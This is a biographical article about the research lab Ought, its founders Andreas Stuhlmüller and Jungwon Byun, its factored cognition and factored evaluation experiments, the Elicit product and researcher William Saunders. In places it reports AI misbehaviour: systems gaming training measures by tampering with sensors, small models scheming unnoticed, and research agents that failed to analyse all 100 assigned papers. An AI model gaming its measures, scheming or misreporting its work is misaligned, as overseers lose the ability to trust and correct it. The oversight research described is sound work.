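# The people of Ought: Andreas Stuhlmüller, Jungwon Byun and the research staff

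## Andreas Stuhlmüller and the founding of Ought

Ought was a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Its staff studied whether people and machines can split hard reasoning into steps small enough for someone to check. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a cognitive scientist, started the lab in 2017 or 2018 and led it until September 2023. That month, Ought sold its main product, the AI research assistant Elicit, to a new company that he now heads. In August 2022, Ought had only ten people, roughly half of them in the San Francisco Bay Area.

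### Factored cognition and process supervision

Most of Ought's work is based on two ideas. Factored cognition means answering a hard question by splitting the work into small pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole. Process supervision means training and checking an AI system on the steps of its reasoning, not only its final result. The two ideas are connected because a supervisor can check steps only if they are separate.

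A good worked example comes from Ought's *AMA*, an "ask me anything" thread that the staff held in August 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about risks from AI. A reader wanted to know what sort of task a small model inside Elicit would get. A staff member answered with the question "Was this a double-blind study?" (A medical trial is double-blind when neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment.) The question breaks down roughly like this:

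- Were the participants blinded?
  - Did the trial use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
    - Does this particular paragraph say that there was one?
  - Could participants tell which group they were in?
- Were the researchers blinded?

At the lowest level, a model gets one paragraph and one question. It typically returns a confidence level and marks the most relevant phrases, which a person can check quickly. If the final answer is wrong, the person can look for the step that caused the error. If the developers had instead trained one large model to go straight from the paper to "yes" or "no", and had scored only that answer, they would not know whether the model was using the description of the trial or had merely learned that papers written in a certain style tend to report double-blind trials.

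### From MIT to a nonprofit lab

Stuhlmüller described his route to Ought in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. After high school he spent a year on a startup, hoping to get rich and use the money to influence the course of AI, but he did not get rich. He went to college to study cognitive science, the nearest thing to AI he could find, and then did a PhD in the subject in Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT and a postdoc with Noah Goodman at Stanford. According to an early Ought team page, he also co-created WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language.

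Such a language lets a researcher describe how data could have arisen, including the role of chance, and then infers the probable causes of the observed data. The model can also include a person's beliefs and plans, so the same method can describe how people reason, including their mistakes. In a 2016 paper listed on his personal site, Stuhlmüller, Owain Evans and Goodman used the method to infer people's preferences from their choices, allowing for false beliefs and for plans that people make but fail to keep. In an experiment, human subjects who saw the same choices gave explanations much like the model's.

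All of this requires someone to state the problem formally first. On an older version of his site, Stuhlmüller gave the example of medicine, where a machine can reason precisely about illness if it has a formal model of how diseases cause symptoms and a starting estimate of how common each disease is. Few people state their problems that way, and by 2016 he was writing about informal questions, such as which career to choose. His *Dialog Markets*, a set of notes from that year, proposed that the asker put up a reward and that humans and machines earn shares of it by contributing useful follow-up questions and replies. Like Ought's later work, the proposal was about people and machines thinking through a vague question together, but it did not yet use Ought's method.

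At the end of his postdoc, Stuhlmüller decided against the standard path of an academic career. He wanted to build tools that help people reason, and he told Latent Space that a university researcher can't really hire great engineers and has to work from one paper to the next. He pursued a startup for a while but decided it was too early, because the technology for putting reasoning into machines did not exist yet. A nonprofit lab could do research in the meantime. He gave this account half a year after Elicit had become a company, so it may make the decision seem tidier than it was.

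### The founding year and the first Open Philanthropy grant

Stuhlmüller was very likely working under the name Ought by the end of 2017, and 2018 is better read as the year the organization acquired legal status and substantial funding. Its largest early funder called it a new organization in May 2018, and the US tax authority recognized it as a charity that year. But slides for a talk by Evans, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, list Stuhlmüller as a collaborator from ought.org. The slides are undated but probably come from a workshop at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, because Ought's project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, links to slides from that workshop, and Evans's slides omit two people who had joined the project by July 2018.

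Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave Ought $525,000 for general support, as described in *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018). The grant was meant to pay mostly for staff, and the likely hires were a web developer, a research engineer, an operations manager and another researcher. The grant page gives the number of hires as up to three in one place and up to four in another. Together with a separate grant from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, the money was meant to last one to three years, depending on how fast Ought hired.

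Open Philanthropy considered this line of research important and neglected, and thought Stuhlmüller was ready to notice problems and adjust his plans. It also relied on the judgment of Christiano, who was excited about Ought but had ties to both organizations. He advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and was putting his own money into Ought, and Ought's early team page lists him as a board member alongside Stuhlmüller and Evans. None of this was hidden, and it would have been hard to find a knowledgeable judge with no ties in such a small field. Still, the 2018 grant is better evidence that Christiano believed in the plan than that outsiders had tested it. Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020.

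The 2018 grant page names only Stuhlmüller as founder. A later Ought team page lists him as "Cofounder & President", and he now writes that he "cofounded" the lab. The change reflects that Jungwon Byun joined after Ought had started. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that the later Ought differed so much from what he had begun that it was fair to call Byun a cofounder.

### Predicting Slow Judgments

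One of Ought's first projects went badly, and there is an unusually full account of how Stuhlmüller spent his time and what he changed afterward. He ran the project with Evans, who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and several of Evans's colleagues there. A Future of Life Institute grant to the two men paid for the work. The grant's number dates it to 2015.

The project concerned judgments that take time and research. Ought's example on the project page was Mitt Romney's claim that, as governor of Massachusetts, he had cut the state's government and not merely slowed its growth. Anyone can guess whether that is true, but being confident takes some checking. Machine learning needs many examples, and collecting enough careful judgments is impractical if each takes five hours. The team's idea was to gather many quick guesses and a few slow judgments, then train a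 model to predict the slow ones. The project was also practice for Ought, because splitting a question among many people is slow and expensive, and a practical version would need a fast model that predicts what the careful process would have concluded.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. Volunteers recruited through social media answered questions in a web app, giving each answer as a probability. Some questions were estimation problems, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and volunteers were not allowed to look anything up for these. Others asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. For these, volunteers could search the web, and the answer key was the verdicts of the fact-checking site Politifact. Volunteers had 15 seconds for a first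 answer to an estimation problem, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. The limits for political statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 judgments on the estimation problems and 7,974 on the political statements.

The data was disappointing for several reasons. Extra time helped less than the team had expected, so the slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones. The median volunteer answered only five questions of a given type, which made it hard to tell skill from luck. On the estimation problems, the team could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the volunteers were all equally good. There were also too few questions, under 2,500 of each type, for a model to learn from the wording what makes a question hard.

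The test results fit that diagnosis. Evans and colleagues scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual slow judgments, so lower scores were better. On the estimation problems, always predicting 50% scored 0.138, and a neural network built to learn the traits of both volunteers and questions scored 0.136. The best method, a fairly simple regression, scored 0.098. It ignored who was answering and what the question said, and used other people's answers to the same question, so it would have had no data for a question nobody had answered yet. The gap was narrower on the political statements, where the best method scored 0.123 and always predicting 50% scored 0.137. Two team members also tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as the simple models.

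In a 2018 progress update, Ought estimated that the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, or ten working weeks, and acknowledged that the scientific gain was small for the work involved. Ryan Carey, one of the Oxford collaborators, surveyed the team about what had gone wrong. For its next academic collaboration, Ought planned to explain the project's purpose more thoroughly to people joining it and to review the project monthly to decide whether to continue, change course or cancel. Ought also postponed further work on slow judgments until it could use data from its own factored cognition experiments, the setting it cared about.

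### Stuhlmüller as a manager

Stuhlmüller wrote a guide for the people he managed, "Working with Andreas", and shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum as "My notes for managees at Ought". The same 2018 update is a more candid source on his early management, because in it Ought criticized its own work on more than one project. The team thought it had probably built Mosaic, its web app for question-splitting experiments, before working out the underlying concepts, and that it should already have run simple experiments with several users.

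Hiring was slow too. Ought had considered 117 potential hires but had not yet hired anyone full-time for the roles it was trying to fill, though it had contractors and a part-time employee. It said this was because its bar was high and, until recently, nobody had been able to spend much time on recruiting. Open Philanthropy had given its grant largely so that Ought could hire, and the 400 hours the founder spent on slow judgments can't have helped. But few organizations publish such figures about their own president. Open Philanthropy's guess that he would notice problems and respond to them looks fair on this evidence, although the monthly reviews were still only planned.

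### The case for decomposition

After Ought began building Elicit, Stuhlmüller had to explain how a tool for searching scientific papers related to AI safety. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username stuhlmueller, that there are roughly two ways to train an AI system. In end-to-end training, developers adjust the whole system at once until its final results score well. The alternative is to decompose the task into subtasks that people can understand. He thought decomposition might prove safer for very capable systems, but only if it could keep up with end-to-end training as models grow. He presented Elicit as the test of whether it could.

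He and Byun gave the full argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* in April 2022. Developers cannot write down a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they train on measures of how good things look. A capable enough system will raise those measures in the easiest way, which might be tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. It has less room to do this if people understand what each component is for and have checked it against that role. They also gave a nearer-term reason. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a model's advice on a thirty-year policy, so people have to judge such advice mostly by the quality of its reasoning.

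In the 2022 question thread, a forum member, Yonatan Cale, objected that the small models might themselves be misaligned, pursuing something other than what their developers intended. Stuhlmüller replied, in a comment collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that narrow, well-specified tasks make it easier to gather feedback and probe for failures. He expected that some end-to-end training would still be needed and argued only that less of it would help. Cale also worried that the assembled system could be very effective at the wrong thing. On this point, Stuhlmüller's case depends on people being able to show by argument, in advance, that a system built from sound parts will itself be sound. That may be true of a literature search, but he did not show that it holds for a system capable enough to be dangerous.

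Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, cited the 2022 post when he discussed process-based supervision but said he had got the idea mainly from Christiano, according to the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process-based supervision*. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that there was historical evidence against their approach. Computer vision and language processing had both begun with structured systems, and end-to-end training had replaced them because it worked much better. OpenAI researchers later found some support for the approach. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, they compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer and found that step-by-step feedback did significantly better, even when they judged only the answers. They tested it on math problems, though, where it is much easier to tell whether a step is right than in policy or medicine.

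In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Stuhlmüller joked about the time "when we were young and naive". He accepted that developers now train the leading models on outcomes, but he still thought the underlying problem was real, and he called it an open question whether the remedy is better checking of outputs or of process. His team had recently told several AI research agents to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked how many papers the agents had analyzed, the reply was an apology for not having done all 100. He called the experiment anecdotal, and his company, Elicit, sells a remedy for the weakness he described. Elicit has the model write out the procedure as a short program, which the software then runs exactly as written.

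Some forum readers worried instead that a tool good enough to help researchers would also speed up AI development. Stuhlmüller agreed that Elicit would contribute something to AI capabilities, but he expected it to reduce the risk of catastrophe overall by improving safety research and drawing developers toward methods that are easier to align. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to accelerate AI noticeably, it would be just as useful to safety researchers, so the benefits would grow along with the harm. He said Ought would favor safety researchers, but admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

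The argument is weaker than it sounds, because benefits and harms can grow together whichever is larger, and which is larger depends heavily on who uses the tool. Part of Stuhlmüller's reassurance on that point was that Ought, as a nonprofit, did not have to make Elicit a commercial success. Since September 2023 Elicit has belonged to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In his Foresight Institute biography, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, he says its current focus is the life sciences.

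## Jungwon Byun, from chief operating officer to co-founder

Ought had trouble finding a chief operating officer in 2018. By December it had considered about 60 candidates, who came from staff contacts, unprompted applications and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. Only four reached an onsite interview. Ought explained in its update that month that it wanted someone to help lead the organization and run it day to day. That person had to understand the research at a high level and do a good share of the recruiting, on top of ordinary operations work. Ought was considering a narrower job instead, such as a director of operations or an operations associate.

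Ought blamed its high hiring standards, but the search had also lost its organizer, Ben West, who left in November for a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. That same month Ought did hire a research engineer from about 70 candidates, so it could fill a post when the job was easier to define.

### How Byun and Stuhlmüller chose each other

Jungwon Byun became Ought's chief operating officer in June 2019. She had studied economics at Yale, worked as a management consultant at Oliver Wyman and headed the Elmseed Enterprise Fund, a student-run microfinance group. She came from Upstart, an online lender, where she was head of growth. According to an undated Ought team page, she helped Upstart increase its revenue and lending fivefold.

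Byun told Latent Space that she had wanted to found something for years. In 2015 she became interested in whether AI could support people with mental health problems before they needed a hospital, but she felt neither she nor the technology was ready. By 2019 she was interested in both AI and crypto, and she chose AI partly because the people seemed nicer and "maybe like slightly more trustworthy". Ought's research appealed to her because it resembled the product she had imagined, which would break overwhelming thoughts into small pieces.

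A close mutual friend introduced Byun to Stuhlmüller. She read what he had published on Ought's website and thought it sounded like her own writing, and friends she asked for advice told her the same. She was looking for someone who shared her values and had different skills. They then wrote each other questions about what they valued and how they would approach various decisions, in a shared document that grew to around 50 pages. Byun also gave Stuhlmüller all her past performance reviews, though he had none to share with her.

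That was a lot of effort for an operations hire. It makes more sense if they already thought of it as choosing a partner. They described it that way on the podcast, though by then they had been running things together for almost five years.

### Titles and duties

Ought's October 2019 update said that Byun had joined as COO and did not call her a co-founder. A later, undated team page lists her as "Cofounder & COO". She was not on the board at that point, which still consisted of Stuhlmüller, Christiano and Evans. While Elicit was still Ought's product, the show notes for an episode of The Cognitive Revolution introduced Byun and Stuhlmüller as co-founders of Ought.

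Stuhlmüller said he shared the co-founder title because Ought had changed so much since he started it. That is fair of the Ought that built Elicit, but it can mislead about the early years, because Ought also made a major change of research direction three months before Byun arrived. In March 2019, it stopped asking participants to split up a task to produce an answer (factored generation) and began asking them to split up the job of judging experts' answers (factored evaluation).

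Her first duties were finance, legal work, recruiting and experiment operations. The new experiments were hard to run. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was being honest about a longer text. Each question the judge asked created a new task for another judge, who could ask more questions in turn. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months and the original question still had no answer. Contractors helped with logistics, payroll and visas, but Ought was soon advertising for another person to join the operations team, having ended up wanting both a leader and someone in a narrower role.

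Byun later explained to Latent Space that Ought's experiments simulated a future in which a machine can read far more than the person who has to check its work. The people who could read everything stood in for a very capable AI system, and those who could read only a little stood in for its human supervisors.

### GPT-2 and the turn to a product

Byun and Stuhlmüller disagreed early on about GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Stuhlmüller spent time experimenting with it, and Byun nagged him to stop. She thought it clearly couldn't do anything and that he was wasting his time on a toy.

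Ought's results from that year show why someone might think so. One project used questions such as which role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. GPT-2 split each question in two (who is the actress, and what did she play?), and the software then searched Google for each part and combined the answers. It got about 30% of the questions right. In another project, the model learned to break down numerical puzzles, such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog, and its steps matched a human's 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might be promising. Byun now says that Stuhlmüller was right, and he was right about what later models would do, although GPT-2 itself was not much use for research.

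In its December 2018 update, Ought admitted that it needed to be clearer about how far it was a research lab and how far it was aiming at a product. Byun told Latent Space that at the start of 2021 they decided to build a product, but the change was probably more gradual. The *Ought* page on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk, includes a November 2020 post by Byun about automating reasoning about the future. In December 2020, she invited people to test a research assistant built on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

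Byun wanted to build a product mainly because it would reach people directly, whereas research reaches them only if somebody else turns it into a product. She said that she and Stuhlmüller were both "product people at heart", and that a product would not have made sense earlier. Stuhlmüller emphasized continuity more. He said Ought could have run its early experiments with models instead of people if good enough models had existed in 2017. In a forum comment, he added that working on a real application had brought the lab's research assumptions closer to actual use.

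As they told Latent Space, they first considered literature review but expected many other people to build tools for it, so they made a forecasting assistant instead. It was supposed to help people turn vague beliefs into probabilities, for example about whether China will invade Taiwan. After a few months they concluded that a lack of research, more than difficulty with probabilities, kept people from making interesting forecasts. GPT-3 could do many things, so Ought widened the tool into a general research assistant and tried ways to find experts and improve research questions. The sign-up form asked people why they had come, and the overwhelming answer was literature review. The team still didn't want to do it because it sounded so hard, but eventually gave in.

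By 2022 they were using literature review as a main example of their method. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, Ought's two leaders described how one of them might find out whether to take iron supplements:

1. Decide what kind of supplement and what benefit the question is about.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Check each study. Were the subjects similar to the person asking? Was it a randomized trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? Is the risk of bias acceptable?
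4. Discard the studies that fail, and summarize what is left.
5. If nothing is left, loosen the question and search again.

They admitted that this was "far from a great process".

In the same post, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued on safety grounds for building such systems early. End-to-end training can nearly always improve a system on a single measure, so they expected strong pressure to use it. They also expected that if early advanced AI systems caused trouble, people would want to switch to systems they could check, but could do so only if someone had already learned how to build good ones. They wrote this more than a year after the turn to a product, so it may not have been the deciding reason in 2020.

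### Running Ought together

Stuhlmüller and Byun published three joint posts within a week in April 2022, the first on process supervision and the second about Elicit. In the third, *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), they called Ought "an applied machine learning lab", a change from December 2018, when it was not actively working on any machine learning projects. In September 2022 they jointly announced that Ought would host a "Lab Meeting" on factored cognition.

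Stuhlmüller and Byun roughly divided their public work. In Ought's August 2022 question thread, Stuhlmüller defended the case for decomposition, while Byun mostly dealt with users and money. Posting as jungofthewon, she reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, that about 10,000 used it each month, and that all the growth had come by word of mouth. Users estimated that it saved them an hour or two a week, and Byun thought Ought would probably run something like a randomized trial at some point. For funding, Ought was testing user donations and might later launch more commercial products, such as a way for research organizations to run Elicit on their own documents. When a reader asked about Ought's ties to effective altruism, Byun replied that some of the staff considered it an important part of their identity and others had only recently heard of it.

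Byun also wrote about the technical work. In a LessWrong comment, posting as jungofthewon, she discussed how to make GPT-3 consistent when it sorts organizations into categories. For example, after the model labels Harvard a "center for innovation", she suggested asking it for its reason, then whether the same reason applies to Microsoft, and then whether Microsoft is a center for innovation. If the answers conflict, the developers can adjust the model until the answers agree, though consistent answers can still be wrong. She said Ought was unlikely to try this soon.

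### Wentworth's criticism and Byun's reply

In August 2022 John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, attacked factored cognition in a LessWrong post that he described as deliberately one-sided. Factored cognition's proponents hope that a huge tree of people, or of AI systems imitating people, could solve problems too hard for any one of them. Each member has only a little time but can pass pieces of the problem down to others. Wentworth argued that such a tree is a bureaucracy, and that real bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate many people and to divide the work into pieces that fit together afterward.

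He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know this. One of his examples was a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the deal is for and the lawyer knows the law, but the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner with legal expertise. People have had centuries to solve that problem and plenty of money to gain by doing so.

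Wentworth also passed on a participant's account of Ought's Relay experiments, in which people took short turns on a mathematical programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. The participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Ought's early figures fit this account fairly well. By December 2018, participants had made 281 ten-minute attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. The figures are weaker evidence than they look, though, because 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, and Ought noted that some participants could not have solved such puzzles even without splitting them up.

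Wentworth invited readers to test his view against their own working lives. Apparently in response, Byun commented that people could play "an endless and uninteresting game" of finding real-world examples for or against factorization. She was more interested in how alignment researchers should update on results. She asked what preregistration (writing down predictions before running an experiment) would look like in the field, how the field could keep an institutional memory, and when more structure would start to get in the way of finding the truth.

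The question about memory bears on another of Wentworth's complaints, that new researchers were taking up the idea without knowing about the earlier failures. Someone else in the thread had predicted, before the first relay game, that ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless on one hard puzzle but might work on a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes.

Byun's comment does not answer the main criticism, however. Wentworth replied that everyday examples are far more plentiful than experiments and take far fewer resources, so a field that sets them aside will learn slowly. He also pointed out that using factorization to align AI requires most hard problems to split well. If so, a steady supply of problems that don't split is a serious objection that a list of successes can't answer. Another commenter offered a better defense, arguing that copies of one AI model would have less office politics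 and could all use a single, carefully designed way of working, whereas a human organization has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted the point about training but said that, if so much depended on it, researchers should be testing it on people now.

Wentworth agreed that some work splits well, most obviously on assembly lines, and Ought could have made the narrower reply that literature review may too. That would be enough for Elicit to work as a product, but not for Ought's larger purpose, because success on a task that happens to split well is weak evidence about the tasks that matter most for AI safety.

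In the question thread a few days later, a reader asked whether anyone besides Elicit was still researching factored cognition. Byun wasn't sure, but cited Wentworth, who had implied, as a warning, that new researchers were interested in it.

### Byun's later views

Byun is now a co-founder of the company Elicit and still speaks for it, including on the San Francisco public television program *What Happens When AI Does The Science?* (KQED, 2026). In June 2026 she told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had always thought about one design problem. People making high-stakes decisions need a model to behave predictably, but "overly deterministic" software goes against the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to outperform hand-built structure.

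Byun said that Elicit runs the model's written procedure exactly, so a customer can apply one process to 10,000 documents and know that number 9,999 gets the same treatment as number five. She said no other model can guarantee this. A few minutes earlier in the same interview, Stuhlmüller had said he thought Anthropic had recently launched a feature with similar properties.

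## The researchers of the human experiments and where they went

### The contractors and their software

Contractors wrote most of Ought's early software because Ought had filled none of its advertised full-time jobs by July 2018. In its update that summer, Ought said working with contractors let it use people for what they did best and then free them for other useful work. The drawback was that it had no "stable, predictable team" committed for the long term.

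Ozzie Gooen designed the Mosaic web app, created the first version with Andrew Schreiber, and then moved on to other projects until Ought needed an architect again. Participants could use Mosaic to split a question into subquestions and split those again, but it couldn't divide the work among several people. Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork, a simpler command-line program, to work out how a later version of Mosaic could handle several users and automate some of their work. Ought expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic after that.

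Another contractor, Zachary Miller, who had been a philosophy professor at the University of Oklahoma, did much of the later work. He added a scheduler to Mosaic after Ought found that assigning tasks by hand was harder than expected. He also added limits on time and text, and "oracles", participants who had all the background and answered the easy subquestions directly so that everyone else could work on those that might not break down further. By October 2019 Miller and Schreiber were working on a replacement, Mosaic2, because Ought had changed the kind of experiment it ran. A permanent team might have had to rebuild Mosaic too.

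Derek Elkins, the research engineer Ought hired in November 2018, built Patchwork's successor, Affable. It stored what a person did with a question and repeated those steps when the same situation came up again. Elkins used the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation, to test how far this could go. He worked through two small expressions by hand, and Affable could then evaluate every other expression without him, including ones whose evaluation never finishes. Ought presented this as a check that a finite number of human actions can automate any computation, but the lambda calculus has exact rules, unlike the questions Ought cared about.

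Ben West, who had run the hiring for Elkins's post, left that same month, but Ben Rachbach stayed. Rachbach had been a software engineer at Wonder Workshop and an analyst at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He joined Ought in 2018 as interim head of operations, buying insurance and setting up the office. In December Ought decided it wanted someone whose main job was running experiments, and Rachbach seems to have taken that role, since a later team page lists him as "Experimenter". Ought did not report in its progress updates where Elkins or Weinstein-Raun went afterward. Gooen was still in touch with the group in 2023, when he recorded a conversation with Owain Evans about truthful AI.

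### Seven sessions of SAT questions

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, with seven to ten people in each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session they answered reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and they generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. Splitting it up took at least one to two hours, so the groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many more with extra time. It also decided that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would work better. The participants had trouble settling on shared habits, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a subquestion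 or return some.

Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". That was reasonable, but the participants were unusually well prepared for this kind of exercise and still took about twelve times as long as one person working alone.

### Goldhaber's relay

Ben Goldhaber tried a looser arrangement in Relay, the turn-taking experiment that John Wentworth later criticized. Relay was Buck Shlegeris's idea, and it used puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of math problems that people solve by writing code. Goldhaber and Evans later reported in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on the puzzles and solved only four.

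They also describe some of the failures. The longest chain had 41 players, who made progress on a puzzle about numbers whose neighboring digits differ by one. One line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too little time to find a mistake in so much unfamiliar work. On another puzzle, the answer was off by 0.00000001 after 13 attempts.

A player who commented on the account remembered sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player can write that test without knowing the full puzzle, which is how factored cognition is meant to work. But somebody has to understand the full puzzle well enough to see that a prime test would help, and each player in a relay has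 little time to do that.

Goldhaber replied that the experiment "didn't turn out to be particularly informative" on the larger question, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. He had learned more about designing software for this sort of teamwork, and later used some of those lessons in templates for group forecasting.

### One honest expert and one malicious one

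Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019 for several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. If experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their work from small pieces. Ought had also found that splitting up any interesting task produced enormous trees of subquestions.

A typical question was what a critic for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. The experiment went like this:

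1. Two experts read the whole review and each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible.
2. A judge, limited to 650 characters, asked the experts up to six questions. The experts could mislead the judge in other ways, but they could not lie about what the review said or where it said it.
3. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between two experts' answers to it under the same rules and could ask further questions.
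4. Eventually a judge had to choose without asking anything. The choices then passed back up the tree until the first judge could pick an answer.

By October 2019 more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, which would require judges to find the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. A single careless judge could let the wrong expert win, and some trees never finished. Ought planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote. It also introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed on one line of questioning to pursue and conceded the rest.

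Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played. Players found tactics, but many relied on the particular rules or on the texts being album reviews. Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use to choose between the answers, and then follow it. The judge would still have to work out which expert's procedure to trust. Saunders also proposed that the experts set out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, so that judges only had to check it. Ought thought no strategy was sufficient alone, but its next experiment closely resembled Saunders's proposal.

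### Forty-nine arguments about movie reviews

Ought (2020) described that experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Saunders, Rachbach, Evans, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller did the research, and Miller and Schreiber built the infrastructure.

An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. In the fullest version, the employee also wrote subclaims to support the claim and picked quotes to support each subclaim. Another expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see the main claim and the subclaims and estimate how likely the claim was if the subclaims were all true. Another might see one subclaim and its quotes.

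At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their probabilities and accepted the claim only if every step passed. The table gives the results for each version with the settings Ought found that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
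| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The results in the bottom row look fairly good if the main worry is accepting something false, as it was for Ought, but they depend on odd settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. For the fullest version, Ought took nearly the lowest probability that any judge had given a step, and passed the step if that number was above 23%. With a more natural choice, the 25th percentile and a threshold of more than 50%, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. It was therefore right on 28 of the 49 claims, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim.

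The judges disagreed widely about the same step, which is why the settings mattered so much. They were also too trusting, and on average gave most steps better than even odds, including steps that supported false claims.

The rules made some false claims hard to catch. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotes described them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but the evidence was scattered through it and the opposing expert could use only a short quote. Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China had spread its political statement abroad, when the reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nothing in the subclaims connected the reviewer's pleasure with the politics, but the opposing expert could only quote the review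 and so could not point out the gap. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. Ought suggested letting opponents write explanations, which would help but would also give a dishonest opponent more room to mislead.

The comparison between the last two rows of the table is more damaging to the larger theory of factored cognition, which works only if extra layers of splitting let people check things they otherwise couldn't. Here the extra layer added almost nothing, although some of the judges who had it could also read more text, and Ought acknowledged that it had not shown a difference. The arguments were short, and Ought's own employees wrote them knowing the purpose of the experiment, so the result is weak evidence for or against the theory in harder cases.

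Ought wrote that it would like to try much deeper trees and, eventually, claims about entire collections of books. It later said that it had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it built Elicit. By then, it had not proven the method or tested the deeper trees that might have shown whether it worked.

### William Saunders

Saunders first visited Ought in September 2018 as a student at the University of Toronto. In 2017 he had written a paper with two of its board members, Evans and Stuhlmüller, on making a learning system safer by letting a person intervene. He joined as a research intern in May 2019 and led the machine learning projects, including the work with GPT-2. His team also measured how much extra data a model needs to halve its error when learning to split questions, and used the estimates to choose a format for its numerical puzzles.

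Saunders writes on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that he worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, on what became its Superalignment team. He first helped develop critiques, in which one language model points out mistakes in another's work. Critiques have much in common with Ought's experiments, including their main difficulty. In a comment on the forum, he noted that a model rewarded for critiques that make people unhappy with a plan might also talk them out of good plans. People would then need something like "recursive evaluation or debate". He thought this was hard but might be tractable.

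He later worked on using language models to explain what goes on inside other language models, and managed a team of four whose work led to an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. He resigned on February 15, 2024.

That September, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build one in as little as three years. He said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that for long periods security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers,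 third-party testing and an independent oversight body. His statements about security and his own team carry more weight than his forecast of when such systems might arrive, because they come from direct experience.

Saunders then worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *William Saunders* now lists him as former technical staff and gives his earlier employers as Google, Ought and OpenAI, which helps distinguish him from others with the same name. He is now an Alignment Science researcher at Anthropic, according to the list of former mentees on Evans's website. He had told the Senate that the pressure to move fast affects the whole industry, so he presumably expected to find it at Anthropic too.

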